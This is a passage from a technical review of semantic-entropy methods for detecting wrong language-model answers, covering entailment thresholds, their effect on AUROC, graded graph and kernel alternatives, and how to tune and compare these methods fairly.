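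Yes-or-no verdicts let an evaluator group answers by meaning and count the answers in each cluster. A result such as "seven answers said Paris and three said Rome" is easy to understand, and a reader can check each cluster by reading the answers in it. The entropy over the clusters has a standard formula and a known range. Dropping the exact score can also remove noise, if the difference between 0.93 and 0.99 reflects wording rather than meaning.

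McCabe and colleagues argue for methods of this kind. They accept that some later measures detect errors better than semantic entropy, but note that these are harder to interpret and have more settings to choose.

Countable meanings also allow evaluators to borrow statistical methods from other fields. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. Applied to answers, this Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

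k × n / (n − f)

where *n* is the number of answers, *k* the number of clusters and *f* the number of clusters with a single answer. Ten answers in clusters of 5, 3, 1 and 1 give 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, which suggests that the model has one more meaning that the sample missed.

McCabe and colleagues used the same idea to correct the frequency-based entropy, which tends to be too low in small samples because rare meanings don't appear. They compared entropies from ten answers with a reference value from 100 answers, for five language models on four datasets. The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations, and a version that also used the graded scores reduced it further. They took the clusters as given, so the comparison doesn't test whether the clusters were right.

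Wrong verdicts can undo this benefit. A false split often creates a cluster with a single answer, which the formula treats as evidence of unseen meanings. If one of ten equivalent answers is wrongly split off, the formula gives 2 × 10 / 9, or about 2.2 meanings instead of 1. McCabe and colleagues note that false splits raise the estimated entropy and small samples lower it. These errors can partly cancel, so an average entropy close to the true value doesn't prove that the clusters are correct.

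## How much do results depend on the threshold, and how should it be set?

Moving the cut-off can change AUROC by almost 0.1, about as much as Farquhar and colleagues gained by comparing meanings instead of exact wordings. The clearest evidence for this comes from cut-offs on the similarity between two vectors, not on entailment scores, so it doesn't show where an entailment threshold should be set.

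### How far AUROC moves with the cut-off

Hoche and colleagues, in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trained an encoder that turns each answer, together with its question, into a vector. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two answers matched if their similarity exceeded τ. The researchers then computed the frequency-based entropy of 20 answers per question and averaged the results over 18 combinations of model and dataset:

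| τ | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.656 | 0.139 |
| 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.743 | 0.137 |
| 0.7 | 0.751 | 0.141 |

AUROC rises at every step through τ = 0.7, by less each time. If τ is so low that every pair matches, the entropy is zero for every question and the AUROC is 0.5. If τ is so high that only identical texts match, the method measures the entropy of exact wordings. The best τ lies between these extremes, and the sweep covers only part of that range. The same reasoning applies to a cut-off on entailment scores.

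The last column shows the average gap between a method's stated confidence and how often the model is right. This gap hardly changes with τ, but that is weak evidence that τ is unimportant, because Hoche and colleagues convert entropies into confidences with a function fitted on separate questions. Such a function can make even a useless score look well calibrated by giving every question the average accuracy as its confidence.

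The choice of τ also affects comparisons between judges. With a DeBERTa judge, the same entropy had an AUROC of 0.612 on these tests. The encoder's lead was 0.112 at τ = 0.5, but it would have been 0.044 at τ = 0.3 and 0.139 at τ = 0.7. The DeBERTa judge used the most probable label, and the researchers didn't try other rules, so it is unknown how much of the gap a better entailment threshold would close.

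The encoder's average similarities on known pairs help to explain the trend:

| Pair | Same answer? | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | yes | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | yes | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answer with the same last four words | no | 0.35 |

At τ = 0.3, a typical pair from either of the bottom two rows counts as a match, so false merges are probably common. Raising τ to 0.5 removes many of them. At 0.6, a typical pair from the second row is rejected even though its answers agree, yet AUROC still rises. The row values are averages, and bare names may have been rare among the sampled answers, so these results don't prove that the stricter judge was less accurate. But they are a reason not to read a higher AUROC as better judgement of meaning.

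Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *SINdex* with a general-purpose sentence encoder. They tried similarity cut-offs of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 on answers from Llama-2-13b-chat. AUROC improved with higher cut-offs on all four datasets, but on TriviaQA it fell above 0.95. Their most lenient cut-off, 0.70, was the strictest in the first study. A cut-off that suits one judge is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another, even when both use cosine similarity.

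The peak at 0.95 may also arise because Abdaljalil and colleagues used the same encoder to grade the answers, marking an answer right only if its similarity to the reference exceeded 0.95. If the encoder gives too low a similarity to a long answer and a short one that agree, it will mark correct long answers as wrong and put them in separate clusters, which raises the entropy. The encoder's mistake will then look like a correctly detected error in the answer. Ruling this out would require an independent way of grading the answers.

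### When a more lenient rule lowers AUROC

Chejarla compared two matching rules, rather than different thresholds, on eight language models' answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Under the first rule, two answers matched only if they were identical apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. The second rule kept all of those matches and added pairs in which a small DeBERTa-v3 classifier found that each answer entailed the other. The grading of answers as right or wrong stayed the same.

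| Method | AUROC, exact match | AUROC, entailment added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 3 samples | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.824 | 0.808 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.822 | 0.807 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples from each of two models | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| Agreement with two check answers | 0.837 | 0.820 |

The last row is Chejarla's own method. It compares a model's answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt and with another model's answer. Adding entailment lowered the AUROC of every method that compares answers, by 0.011 to 0.026.

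This happened even though most of the new matches were right. The classifier merged 9,812 of the 297,463 pairs it scored, or about 3%. In Chejarla's audit of 200 merges, 175 were acceptable and 16 were clearly wrong. Ten of those 16 joined two different names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi".

The few wrong merges may have done more harm than the many correct ones did good, or differences in wording may have been a useful sign of error, and the correct merges removed that sign. Chejarla didn't test how the wrong merges affected each method. Recomputing the AUROC with only the correct merges would separate these explanations, but it would require labelling far more than 200 pairs. A larger classifier might make fewer mistakes about names.

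Changing the rule had little effect on the overall comparison between methods. On average across all six of Chejarla's tasks, the gap between agreement with two check answers and each other method that compares answers changed by no more than 0.004. The agreement method's lead over semantic entropy with ten samples stayed at 0.023. But four of the tasks had numbers or multiple-choice letters as answers and never used the classifier, so the average understates the effect on the two that did.

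On the two tasks that used entailment, some close rankings reversed. Drawing the ten samples from two models instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.006 with exact match, but lowered it by 0.005 when entailment was added. Changing the matching rule may reverse a lead of 0.005 over another method, but probably not a large one.

### Why the best τ for AUROC may misjudge meaning

High entropy for a wrong answer raises the AUROC whether the model gave answers with different meanings or the judge split paraphrases of the same answer. If a model words its wrong answers in more varied ways than its right ones, these false splits will raise the AUROC.

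Here is an invented example in which a model answers four questions ten times each:

| Question | Model's main answer | The ten samples | Entropy, accurate judge | Entropy, overly strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | one meaning in one wording | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | nine with one meaning, one with another | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | wrong | one meaning in two wordings, five of each | 0 | 0.69 |
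| 4 | wrong | two meanings, five of each | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs. With the accurate judge, question 4 has higher entropy than questions 1 and 2, which the model got right, while question 3 ties with question 1 and has lower entropy than question 2. Counting the tie as half gives an AUROC of 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The strict judge makes 25 false splits on question 3 but gets a perfect AUROC of 1.

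The same strictness can also lower AUROC. If the two wordings had occurred in question 1 instead of question 3, the strict judge's AUROC would have been 0.38, while the accurate judge's would have stayed at 0.63. The best τ for AUROC therefore depends partly on how a model words its right and wrong answers, which can change with the model, the prompt and the topic.

An experiment by Ilia and Aziz shows that even accurate clusters don't guarantee a high AUROC. For their 50 ambiguous questions, they clustered the answers by hand instead of using the entailment model, and also graded the language models' answers by hand. Semantic entropy still did much worse than a measure based on the share of sampled answers that were acceptable, even when a prompted language model, not a person, decided which answers were acceptable. No choice of τ could have closed that gap, because the clusters already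 followed human judgement. The sample is small, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary factual questions than on these ambiguous ones.

They also found that grading mistakes matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers instead of a person, the better uncertainty measures lost more AUROC than the worse ones. By the same logic, unreliable grades could make a good threshold and a bad one look more alike than they are.

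Changing τ can also do little when a model keeps repeating the same error. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy on these questions across four fairly small language models, including 0.58 for Qwen2-7B. They attribute the weak results of such measures to models that confidently assert the wrong answer. When every sample repeats the same misconception, changing τ could help only if it happened to wrongly split paraphrases of misconceptions more often than paraphrases of correct answers.

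If an evaluator wants to count how many different things a model said, τ should be chosen using pairs of answers labelled for whether they mean the same. If the only aim is to rank answers by their risk of error, the evaluator can reasonably choose the τ with the best AUROC on separate questions, but shouldn't present the resulting clusters as a reliable count of meanings.

### Choosing τ from labelled pairs

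For a judge of meaning, the following procedure works with any graded score:

1. **Collect answers from the model under test.** Use the prompt, temperature and number of samples planned for the real evaluation.
2. **Score every pair in both directions and save the scores.** Trying another τ then takes no further runs of the classifier. Hoche and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds per question to compare 20 answers with DeBERTa, so 1,000 questions would take about 20 minutes.
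3. **Label a sample of pairs by hand.** First write down how to treat extra detail and refusals. Having two people label some of the same pairs shows how often the rule leaves room for disagreement.
4. **Plot both error rates against τ.** The false-merge rate is the share of different pairs that the judge merges. The false-split rate is the share of equivalent pairs that it separates.
5. **Choose τ by cost, then fix it.** Run the final evaluation on questions that played no part in the choice.

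Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pairs, of which 700 are equivalent and 300 are different, and the evaluator is considering two thresholds:

| | Lower τ | Higher τ |
|---|---|---|
| False splits, out of 700 | 35 (5%) | 140 (20%) |
| False merges, out of 300 | 60 (20%) | 15 (5%) |
| Correct verdicts | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 95 | 155 |
| Total cost if a false merge costs 5 | 335 | 215 |

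The lower threshold is better if both errors are equally bad, and the higher one is better if a false merge costs five times as much as a false split. They break even when a false merge costs *c* times as much, where

35 + 60c = 140 + 15c

This gives *c* = 105/45, or about 2.3. The evaluator only has to judge whether a false merge is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false split.

The best threshold also depends on how many pairs are equivalent. In general, the expected cost per pair is

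cost = π × s × C_split + (1 − π) × m × C_merge

Here π is the share of equivalent pairs, *s* and *m* are the false-split and false-merge rates, and the two *C*s are the weights given to each kind of error. If a model varied its answers more, so that only 300 of 1,000 pairs were equivalent, the same error rates would produce 155 errors at the lower threshold and 95 at the higher one. The higher threshold would then be better even with equal weights. The labelled pairs should therefore come from the model under test, and a study should report error rates as well as the total number of errors.

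Estimating these rates precisely takes many labelled pairs. If a model falsely merges 60 of 300 pairs whose answers differ in meaning, the 95% confidence interval for the false-merge rate is about 16% to 25%. If it falsely merges 6 of 30, the estimate is still 20%, but the interval widens to about 10% to 37%. Pairs from the same question tend to share errors, so a few pairs from each of many questions are more informative than all the pairs from a few questions.

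Random sampling can waste labelling effort if nearly all pairs score close to 0 or 1. An evaluator can instead label extra pairs with intermediate scores, where the choice of τ changes the verdict, and weight each labelled pair by the number of pairs it represents. If 50 labelled pairs represent a score range containing 1,000 pairs, each counts as 20. The evaluator should still label some pairs with extreme scores, because the classifier can be wrong even when its score is close to 0 or 1.

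The number of misjudged pairs only approximates the harm those errors do. A system might act on an answer without human review only when all the samples match. In Chejarla's main experiment, which used exact match for short answers, this rule let the system act on 72.5% of questions with five samples, and it was wrong on 7.9% of those. With ten samples, it acted on 67.6% and was wrong on 6.3% of those. Under this rule, a false split matters if it sends a correct answer to a reviewer, and a false merge matters if it hides the only disagreement about a wrong answer. If the evaluator has graded questions, it is better to count these outcomes directly for each τ.

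Some systems also use a second cut-off, an entropy limit above which an answer counts as too uncertain. Raising τ creates more clusters and usually raises the entropy, so a limit chosen at one τ may send far too many answers to review at a higher one. The evaluator should therefore set τ before the entropy limit.

### Tuning on the questions used for the final score

Trying several thresholds on the test questions and reporting the best result makes a method look better than it is. Suppose five thresholds are equally good, and chance shifts each measured AUROC independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the five measurements will be about 0.023 too high on average. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because all the thresholds are tested on the same questions and their errors tend to be correlated.

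Abdaljalil and colleagues compared cut-offs on the same four datasets they used for their main results, and kept 0.95. The reported AUROC may therefore slightly overstate how well their method performs, but results improved steadily up to 0.95, so it is unlikely to have come out best by pure luck. They acknowledge that a fixed cut-off may not suit other settings.

Hoche and colleagues kept τ = 0.5 although 0.7 would have raised their average AUROC by 0.027. Nothing else in their method depended on the evaluation data, and they wanted to avoid choosing τ from the results. This is a good reason not to switch to 0.7, but a weak reason to use 0.5 in particular, since a cosine of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance that two answers agree. They trained the encoder on graded answers to questions from NQ-Open, which wasn't one of their test datasets. They could have set aside some of those questions to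 choose τ without using the test data.

Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal tuned their settings separately for each of 20 pairings of language model and dataset. Their threshold, τ, limits the average distance between a cluster's members and its most central answer, so a smaller value is stricter. For each pairing, they tried nine values of τ with 50 values of a second setting that affects the number of clusters. Of the 450 combinations, they chose the one with the best average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation.

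| Language model | Average τ chosen | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.10–0.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.13 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.23 | 0.20–0.25 |

The best threshold differed by a factor of about two between language models, even though the encoder was the same. This is some evidence for setting the threshold separately for each model. For two of the models, the best threshold was sometimes 0.10, the smallest value in the search, so an even stricter one might have worked better.

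Cross-validation can still give inflated results, depending on how it is used. It normally fits a method on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, but this clustering method has nothing to fit except its two settings. Choosing the settings with the best average over all five parts is therefore almost the same as choosing the best settings on the whole dataset. If the final AUROC is computed on the same questions, it will be too high. Choosing the settings on four parts, scoring them on the fifth, and repeating this for each part would avoid the problem.

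For Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B, the tuned method's AUROC ranged from 0.010 below to 0.017 above that of ordinary semantic entropy, depending on the dataset. The reported standard deviations are 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal do not describe a similar search for the entailment baseline, so tuning alone could account for a lead this small.

Tuning for AUROC also requires questions with graded answers for every new model and dataset. Semantic entropy is attractive partly because it can be computed without such grades. If each model has its own τ, the entropies of different models are hard to compare, since one may be higher only because its threshold is stricter. A study that ranks models by consistency should use the same τ for all of them and check that the ranking holds at other values.

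Chejarla's study shows a safer way to choose between designs, although Chejarla was choosing which answers to compare, not a threshold. Chejarla chose the best combination on half of the questions and reported its results on the other half. Its lead over semantic entropy with ten samples was 0.019 on the second half and 0.023 on all the questions. Because Chejarla had seen the overall results before making the split, the stronger check was CommonsenseQA, a new dataset added after the design was final, where the lead was 0.049.

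An evaluator can choose the threshold τ on one set of questions and test it on another. Reporting results for several values on either side of the chosen one lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on that choice. If method A beats method B at τ = 0.5 but loses at 0.4 and 0.6, the study has not shown that A is better.

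## Do methods that keep the graded scores work better?

In most published comparisons, methods that avoid a yes-or-no verdict on each pair of answers detect wrong answers better than semantic entropy. It is much less clear that dropping the cut-off explains this, because these methods usually change several things at once, and one of the most successful uses only the entailment model's labels, not its probabilities.

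### Scores from a weighted graph

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, treat the sampled answers as points in a graph. A line joins every two answers, and its weight is the average of the pair's two entailment scores:

w_ij = (a_ij + a_ji) / 2

Here a_ij is the entailment score with answer *i* as the premise and answer *j* as the hypothesis. An answer entails itself, so its weight with itself is 1. The degree of an answer, d_i, is the sum of its weights with all *m* answers, including itself, so an answer that agrees with most of the others has a high degree. The degree score measures the average disagreement:

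U_deg = 1 − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_m) / m²

In the earlier example about when a shop opened, the three pairs of answers had scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.41. The degrees are 2.03 for A, 2.20 for B and 1.99 for C, so the degree score is 1 − 6.22/9 = 0.31. This score doesn't depend on the order of the answers or on a threshold, whereas the entropy for the same answers ranged from 0 to 1.10.

In methods that keep the graded scores, small changes in an entailment score also have small effects. For two answers with an entailment score of w, the degree score is (1 − w)/2, so it rises only from 0.245 to 0.255 when w falls from 0.51 to 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same change raises the frequency-based entropy from 0 to 0.69.

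Dividing an answer's degree by *m* gives a confidence score, which is 0.73 for B, 0.68 for A and 0.66 for C. Semantic entropy gives one number for the whole question, so it can't help an evaluator choose among the answers.

Lin and colleagues' other main measure is a continuous count of meanings. It uses the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix with these entries:

L_ij = 1 − w_ij/d_i if i = j, and −w_ij / √(d_i d_j) otherwise

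The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors that keep their direction. If λ_1, …, λ_m are the eigenvalues of L, the eigenvalue score is

U_eig = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k)

If the weight is 1 between answers in the same group and 0 between answers in different groups, the score equals the number of groups, and so the number of meanings. This is because each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the score, and all the other eigenvalues are 1 and add nothing. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Rome" therefore score 2. Intermediate weights give values in between. For two answers the score is 2/(1 + *w*), which rises from 1 to 2 as *w* falls from 1 to 0, and for the three answers about the shop it is 1.45.

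Lin and colleagues found that the choice of formula mattered less than the choice of weights. Weights of one minus the probability of contradiction worked less well than weights based on entailment. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, one model gave answers such as "There's no cure" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Most of the answers were poor, but few contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based weights wrongly indicated low uncertainty where the entailment-based weights indicated high.

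### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use this example to argue for a measure that gives related answers partial credit. Their main version works as follows:

1. **Weight each pair.** The entailment model labels the pair in both directions. Each label of entailment earns 1 point, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, so a pair's weight is between 0 and 2.
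2. **Form the Laplacian.** This version is L = D − W, where W holds the weights and D is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight.
3. **Compute the heat kernel.** This is the matrix K = exp(−tL). Imagine placing one unit of heat on answer *i* and letting it flow along the lines of the graph for a time *t*. The entry K_ij is the amount that reaches answer *j*.
4. **Rescale.** Dividing each entry K_ij by m√(K_ii K_jj) makes every diagonal entry 1/m.
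5. **Take the von Neumann entropy.** The eigenvalues μ_k of the rescaled kernel are never negative and add up to 1, so the usual entropy formula applies to them: −Σ μ_k ln μ_k.

If no heat flows, all eigenvalues are 1/m and the entropy is at its maximum, ln m. If the heat spreads evenly over all the answers, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0.

The table shows results for ten answers in which every pair has the same labels, with the default *t* = 0.3. Semantic entropy is the frequency-based version with strict two-way entailment.

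| Labels for every pair | Weight | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 1.5 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction in both directions | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the last three rows. In the second row, the answers add more and more detail without disagreeing, like "1998" and "1 October 1998", and the kernel method assigns them only slight uncertainty.

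Nikitin and colleagues prove that their method includes semantic entropy as a special case. In that case, the kernel entry for two answers in the same cluster is the cluster's probability divided by the number of answers in it, and the entry for two answers in different clusters is 0. With nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Rome", every same-cluster entry is 0.1. The nine-by-nine block for "Paris" has one eigenvalue of 0.9 and eight of 0, and the single entry for "Rome" has an eigenvalue of 0.1, so the von Neumann entropy is 0.33, the same as the semantic entropy.

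The proof shows that some kernel reproduces semantic entropy for any set of clusters, but not that the heat kernel does. In the first row of the table, the heat kernel gives 0.15, while semantic entropy is 0. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the heat kernel detects errors at least as well as semantic entropy.

### Pairwise similarities and soft clusters

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models give longer one-sentence answers. It ignores how spread out the answers are within a cluster and how far apart the clusters are. Their alternative works directly with a similarity *f* for each pair of answers:

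U = −(1/m) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp(f_ij / s)

The inner sum is large for an answer that resembles many others, so agreement lowers the score. The setting *s* controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. Semantic entropy is a special case of this method. The similarity need not come from an entailment model. McCabe and colleagues report that the best-performing version used word overlap.

Soft clustering lets an answer belong partly to several clusters. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, multiply the entailment scores from the two directions, combine the product with the similarity of the answers' vectors, and build a graph from the results. The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian determine how much each answer belongs to each of a fixed number of clusters. Li and Du then compute an entropy that gives extra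 weight to the dominant meanings.

When Li and Du replaced the shares with a rule that put each answer wholly in one cluster, AUROC fell on all four question-answering datasets they tested. This is useful evidence against hard cluster boundaries, but it doesn't measure the effect of applying a cut-off to the entailment scores, because both versions built their graph from scores with no cut-off.

The method's uncertainty score can also depend on the arbitrary signs of the eigenvectors that the software returns, unless the program fixes those signs. Multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives an equally valid eigenvector but changes the shares that the formula assigns.

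Some soft methods still use a cut-off. For example, *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a method that first forms clusters by merging answer vectors up to a maximum distance ε, then gives each answer a share in each cluster. A lower ε makes the clusters stricter, as a higher τ does for entailment scores.

### What the comparisons found

Hoche and colleagues, in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared semantic entropy with two kernel methods on 18 combinations of model and dataset. The second kernel, called Matérn, is a more flexible relative of the heat kernel. The table gives the average AUROC with a DeBERTa entailment model and with the encoder that they trained to recognise answers that agree:

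| Source of the pair scores | Semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.682 |
| Trained encoder | 0.726 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

With the entailment model, the heat kernel beat semantic entropy by an average of 0.067 across the six datasets. Much of that lead came from TriviaQA, where the heat kernel scored 0.747 and semantic entropy scored 0.577. On the other five datasets, the average lead was 0.046. Partial credit probably explains some of the lead, because it reduces the effect of the entailment model wrongly separating long and short answers that mean the same.

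McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty measures by how well they detected wrong answers from five language models on three datasets. These are the 95% intervals for some of the ranks:

| Measure | How it compares answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score | entailment probabilities | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | entailment labels with partial credit | 1–3 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | no comparison of meaning | 3–4 |
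| Pairwise-similarity entropy | word overlap | 6 |
| Number of clusters | yes-or-no verdicts | 7–11 |
| Semantic entropy | yes-or-no verdicts | 7–11 |

The two graph methods clearly did best among those that used the entailment model. But the entropy of exact wordings, which does not compare meanings, also ranked above semantic entropy. Ranking above semantic entropy in this study is therefore weak evidence that a method measures meaning better. The clusters may have been poor, or variation in wording may itself have been a sign of error, as Chejarla's results also suggested.

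The rank intervals may be too narrow. To allow for uncertainty in each AUROC, McCabe and colleagues simulated 100 contests between each pair of measures for every model and dataset, then computed the intervals from those contests. Simulated contests add no new questions, models or datasets, so counting them as separate observations would overstate the evidence.

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 language models on five datasets, asking for each answer in one brief but complete sentence. Their heat-kernel method usually beat semantic entropy. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on SVAMP, a set of mathematics word problems. For Falcon 40B Instruct, it rose from 0.85 to 0.92 on biomedical questions but fell from 0.78 to 0.76 on Natural Questions. The advantage was large for models trained to follow instructions and marginal for the others.

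Lin and colleagues used a different measure of success. If an evaluator rejects the most uncertain questions first, the accuracy on the remaining questions should rise. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve, or AUARC, is the average of this accuracy over all rejection rates. These are the results for LLaMA 2, in percent, with 20 answers per question:

| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
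|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 76.2 | 78.7 | 44.1 |
| Number of clusters | 91.4 | 83.7 | 57.6 |
| Average word overlap | 91.7 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| Eigenvalue score | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 94.0 | 89.3 | 62.4 |
| Perfect order | 96.5 | 96.9 | 77.6 |

The eigenvalue score beat the number of clusters on all three datasets, but the cluster count was a weak baseline. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset in the study, the cluster count also lost to average word overlap (Rouge-L), which doesn't use an entailment model. Semantic entropy, which combines the clusters with token probabilities, came close to the eigenvalue score on two datasets and beat it on TriviaQA. But the pattern varied between models, and for the original LLaMA on TriviaQA, the eigenvalue score beat semantic entropy by 85.0 to 79.2.

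### Does the cut-off explain the difference?

Semantic entropy and the graph methods differ in more than the cut-off. The usual clustering procedure compares an answer with one member of each cluster, while the graph methods compare every pair of answers. The graph methods also average the scores for the two directions or add their points, so they give partial credit for entailment in only one direction, which the strict rule treats as a difference in meaning. They also summarise the results with a different formula. Any of these differences could raise the AUROC even if keeping the graded scores did not help.

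The weights in the label-based kernel method can take only five values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), so entailment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 usually count the same. Nikitin and colleagues also tried weights based on DeBERTa's probabilities. Both versions beat semantic entropy, but the label-based version did better over 48 experiments. The partial credit for neutral labels and the use of all pairs may therefore matter more than the exact scores.

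The encoder results from Hoche and colleagues support the same conclusion. Raising their cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 improved the score for frequency-based entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, close to the kernel methods' 0.756. Most of the original 0.032 gap therefore came from where the cut-off was set rather than from using one at all. The original comparison favoured the kernel methods because it used their best-performing settings but an untuned cut-off. Hoche and colleagues didn't vary the cut-off for the entailment model, where the gap was larger.

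Comparing the number of clusters with the eigenvalue score comes closer to a fair test, because the two are equal when all weights are 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups. But to count clusters, Lin and colleagues merged two answers whenever entailment was more probable than contradiction in both directions. This amounts to ignoring the neutral label, which makes false merges more likely. For the eigenvalue score, they used the ordinary entailment probability. McCabe and colleagues made a better comparison by requiring entailment in both directions for their clusters, but the two methods still differed in how they treated the two directions and which pairs of answers they used.

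A direct test would change only the cut-off:

1. Score every pair of answers in both directions with one entailment model, and keep the lower of the two scores.
2. Compute the degree score or the eigenvalue score from these numbers.
3. Replace each number with 1 if it exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, and apply the same formula again.
4. Choose τ on separate questions, and compare the AUROCs of the two versions on the same test questions.

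Here are both versions for the three answers about the shop:

| Pair scores | Degree score | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncut | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| Cut at 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut at 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Cut at 0.6 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Cut at 0.7 | 0.67 | 3 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the matches aren't transitive, but the eigenvalue score still doesn't depend on the order of the answers. It is 1.5, between one meaning and two. An evaluator can therefore avoid the order problem by changing the formula and still keep yes-or-no verdicts.

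Graded scores can improve AUROC by breaking ties between questions. With ten answers per question, the number of clusters can take only ten values and the frequency-based entropy at most 42, so many questions tie. Suppose a model's ten answers form a single cluster on each of two questions, with an average entailment score of 0.99 on the question it got right and 0.93 on the one it got wrong. Semantic entropy is 0 for both, but the degree score ranks them correctly. It does so even if the lower average only reflects more varied wording, so a better AUROC would not prove that the graded method measures similarity of meaning more accurately.

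### New settings and inherited errors

Most graded methods replace the threshold with their own settings. The heat kernel needs a value of *t*, which in effect determines how far neutral answers count as agreeing. This choice can matter as much as τ. For ten answers that are all neutral to one another, the kernel language entropy is 2.23 at *t* = 0.1, 1.30 at *t* = 0.3 and less than 0.01 at *t* = 1.

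Nikitin and colleagues propose choosing *t* without labelled questions. They add lines to an artificial graph one at a time, watch how the entropy falls, and rule out values of *t* at which it drops to zero almost immediately. Their defaults performed about as well as settings tuned on 100 questions per dataset. Li and Du's method has four settings. They chose one, the order of the entropy, after comparing six values on the same four datasets they used for their main results. The degree and eigenvalue scores need no such tuning, which is a good reason to try them first.

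All these methods also need a final cut-off if a system has to decide which answers to accept. They need the scores for every pair, so they always take as many runs of the classifier as the usual procedure does in its worst case. The matrix calculations add almost no time. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.21 seconds per question for the heat kernel and 1.18 seconds for semantic entropy, with 20 answers per question.

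Keeping the scores can't correct an entailment model that scores the wrong pairs highly. Suppose five short answers and five long ones all mean the same, and the model scores each short–long pair at 0.29, the average that Hoche and colleagues found for such pairs. Suppose another question has five answers of "kiwano" and five of "kiwi", and the model scores the mixed pairs at 0.45. In both cases, pairs within a group of five score 1:

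| Ten answers | Correct degree score | Cut at 0.5 | Uncut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five short and five long, same meaning | 0 | 0.50 | 0.355 |
| Five "kiwano" and five "kiwi" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

The graded scores reduce the error on the first question but introduce one on the second, where the cut-off had given the right result. They also rank the two questions in the wrong order, assigning more uncertainty to the one whose answers all agree.

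An evaluator with labelled pairs could first convert each score into an estimated probability that the two answers mean the same. In this example, the conversion would also have to account for length, because the equivalent pairs score lower than the non-equivalent ones and an increasing function of the score alone cannot reverse that order.

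## Do other judges of equivalence work better?

Replacing the entailment model can improve error detection more than replacing the formula that summarises its scores. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, replacing semantic entropy with the heat kernel raised average AUROC by 0.067, while keeping semantic entropy and replacing the entailment model with a purpose-trained encoder raised it by 0.116. The evidence for other replacements is more mixed. Prompted language models seem to help mainly with sentence-length answers, and general sentence embeddings can score two contradictory answers as nearly identical.

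The judges also differ in cost, largely because some compare answers in pairs and others process each answer once. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, and a test in both directions doubles that:

| Judge | Most model runs for 20 answers | What one run does |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 380 | scores one ordered pair |
| Prompted language model | 380 | labels one ordered pair |
| Sentence embeddings or trained encoder | 20 | turns one answer into a vector |
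| Language model that extracts a short answer | 20, plus the comparisons | shortens one answer |

### Prompted language models

Farquhar and colleagues say they preferred GPT-3.5 to DeBERTa in their main experiments because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and the resulting entropies were good at detecting errors. They asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer semantically entails the other.

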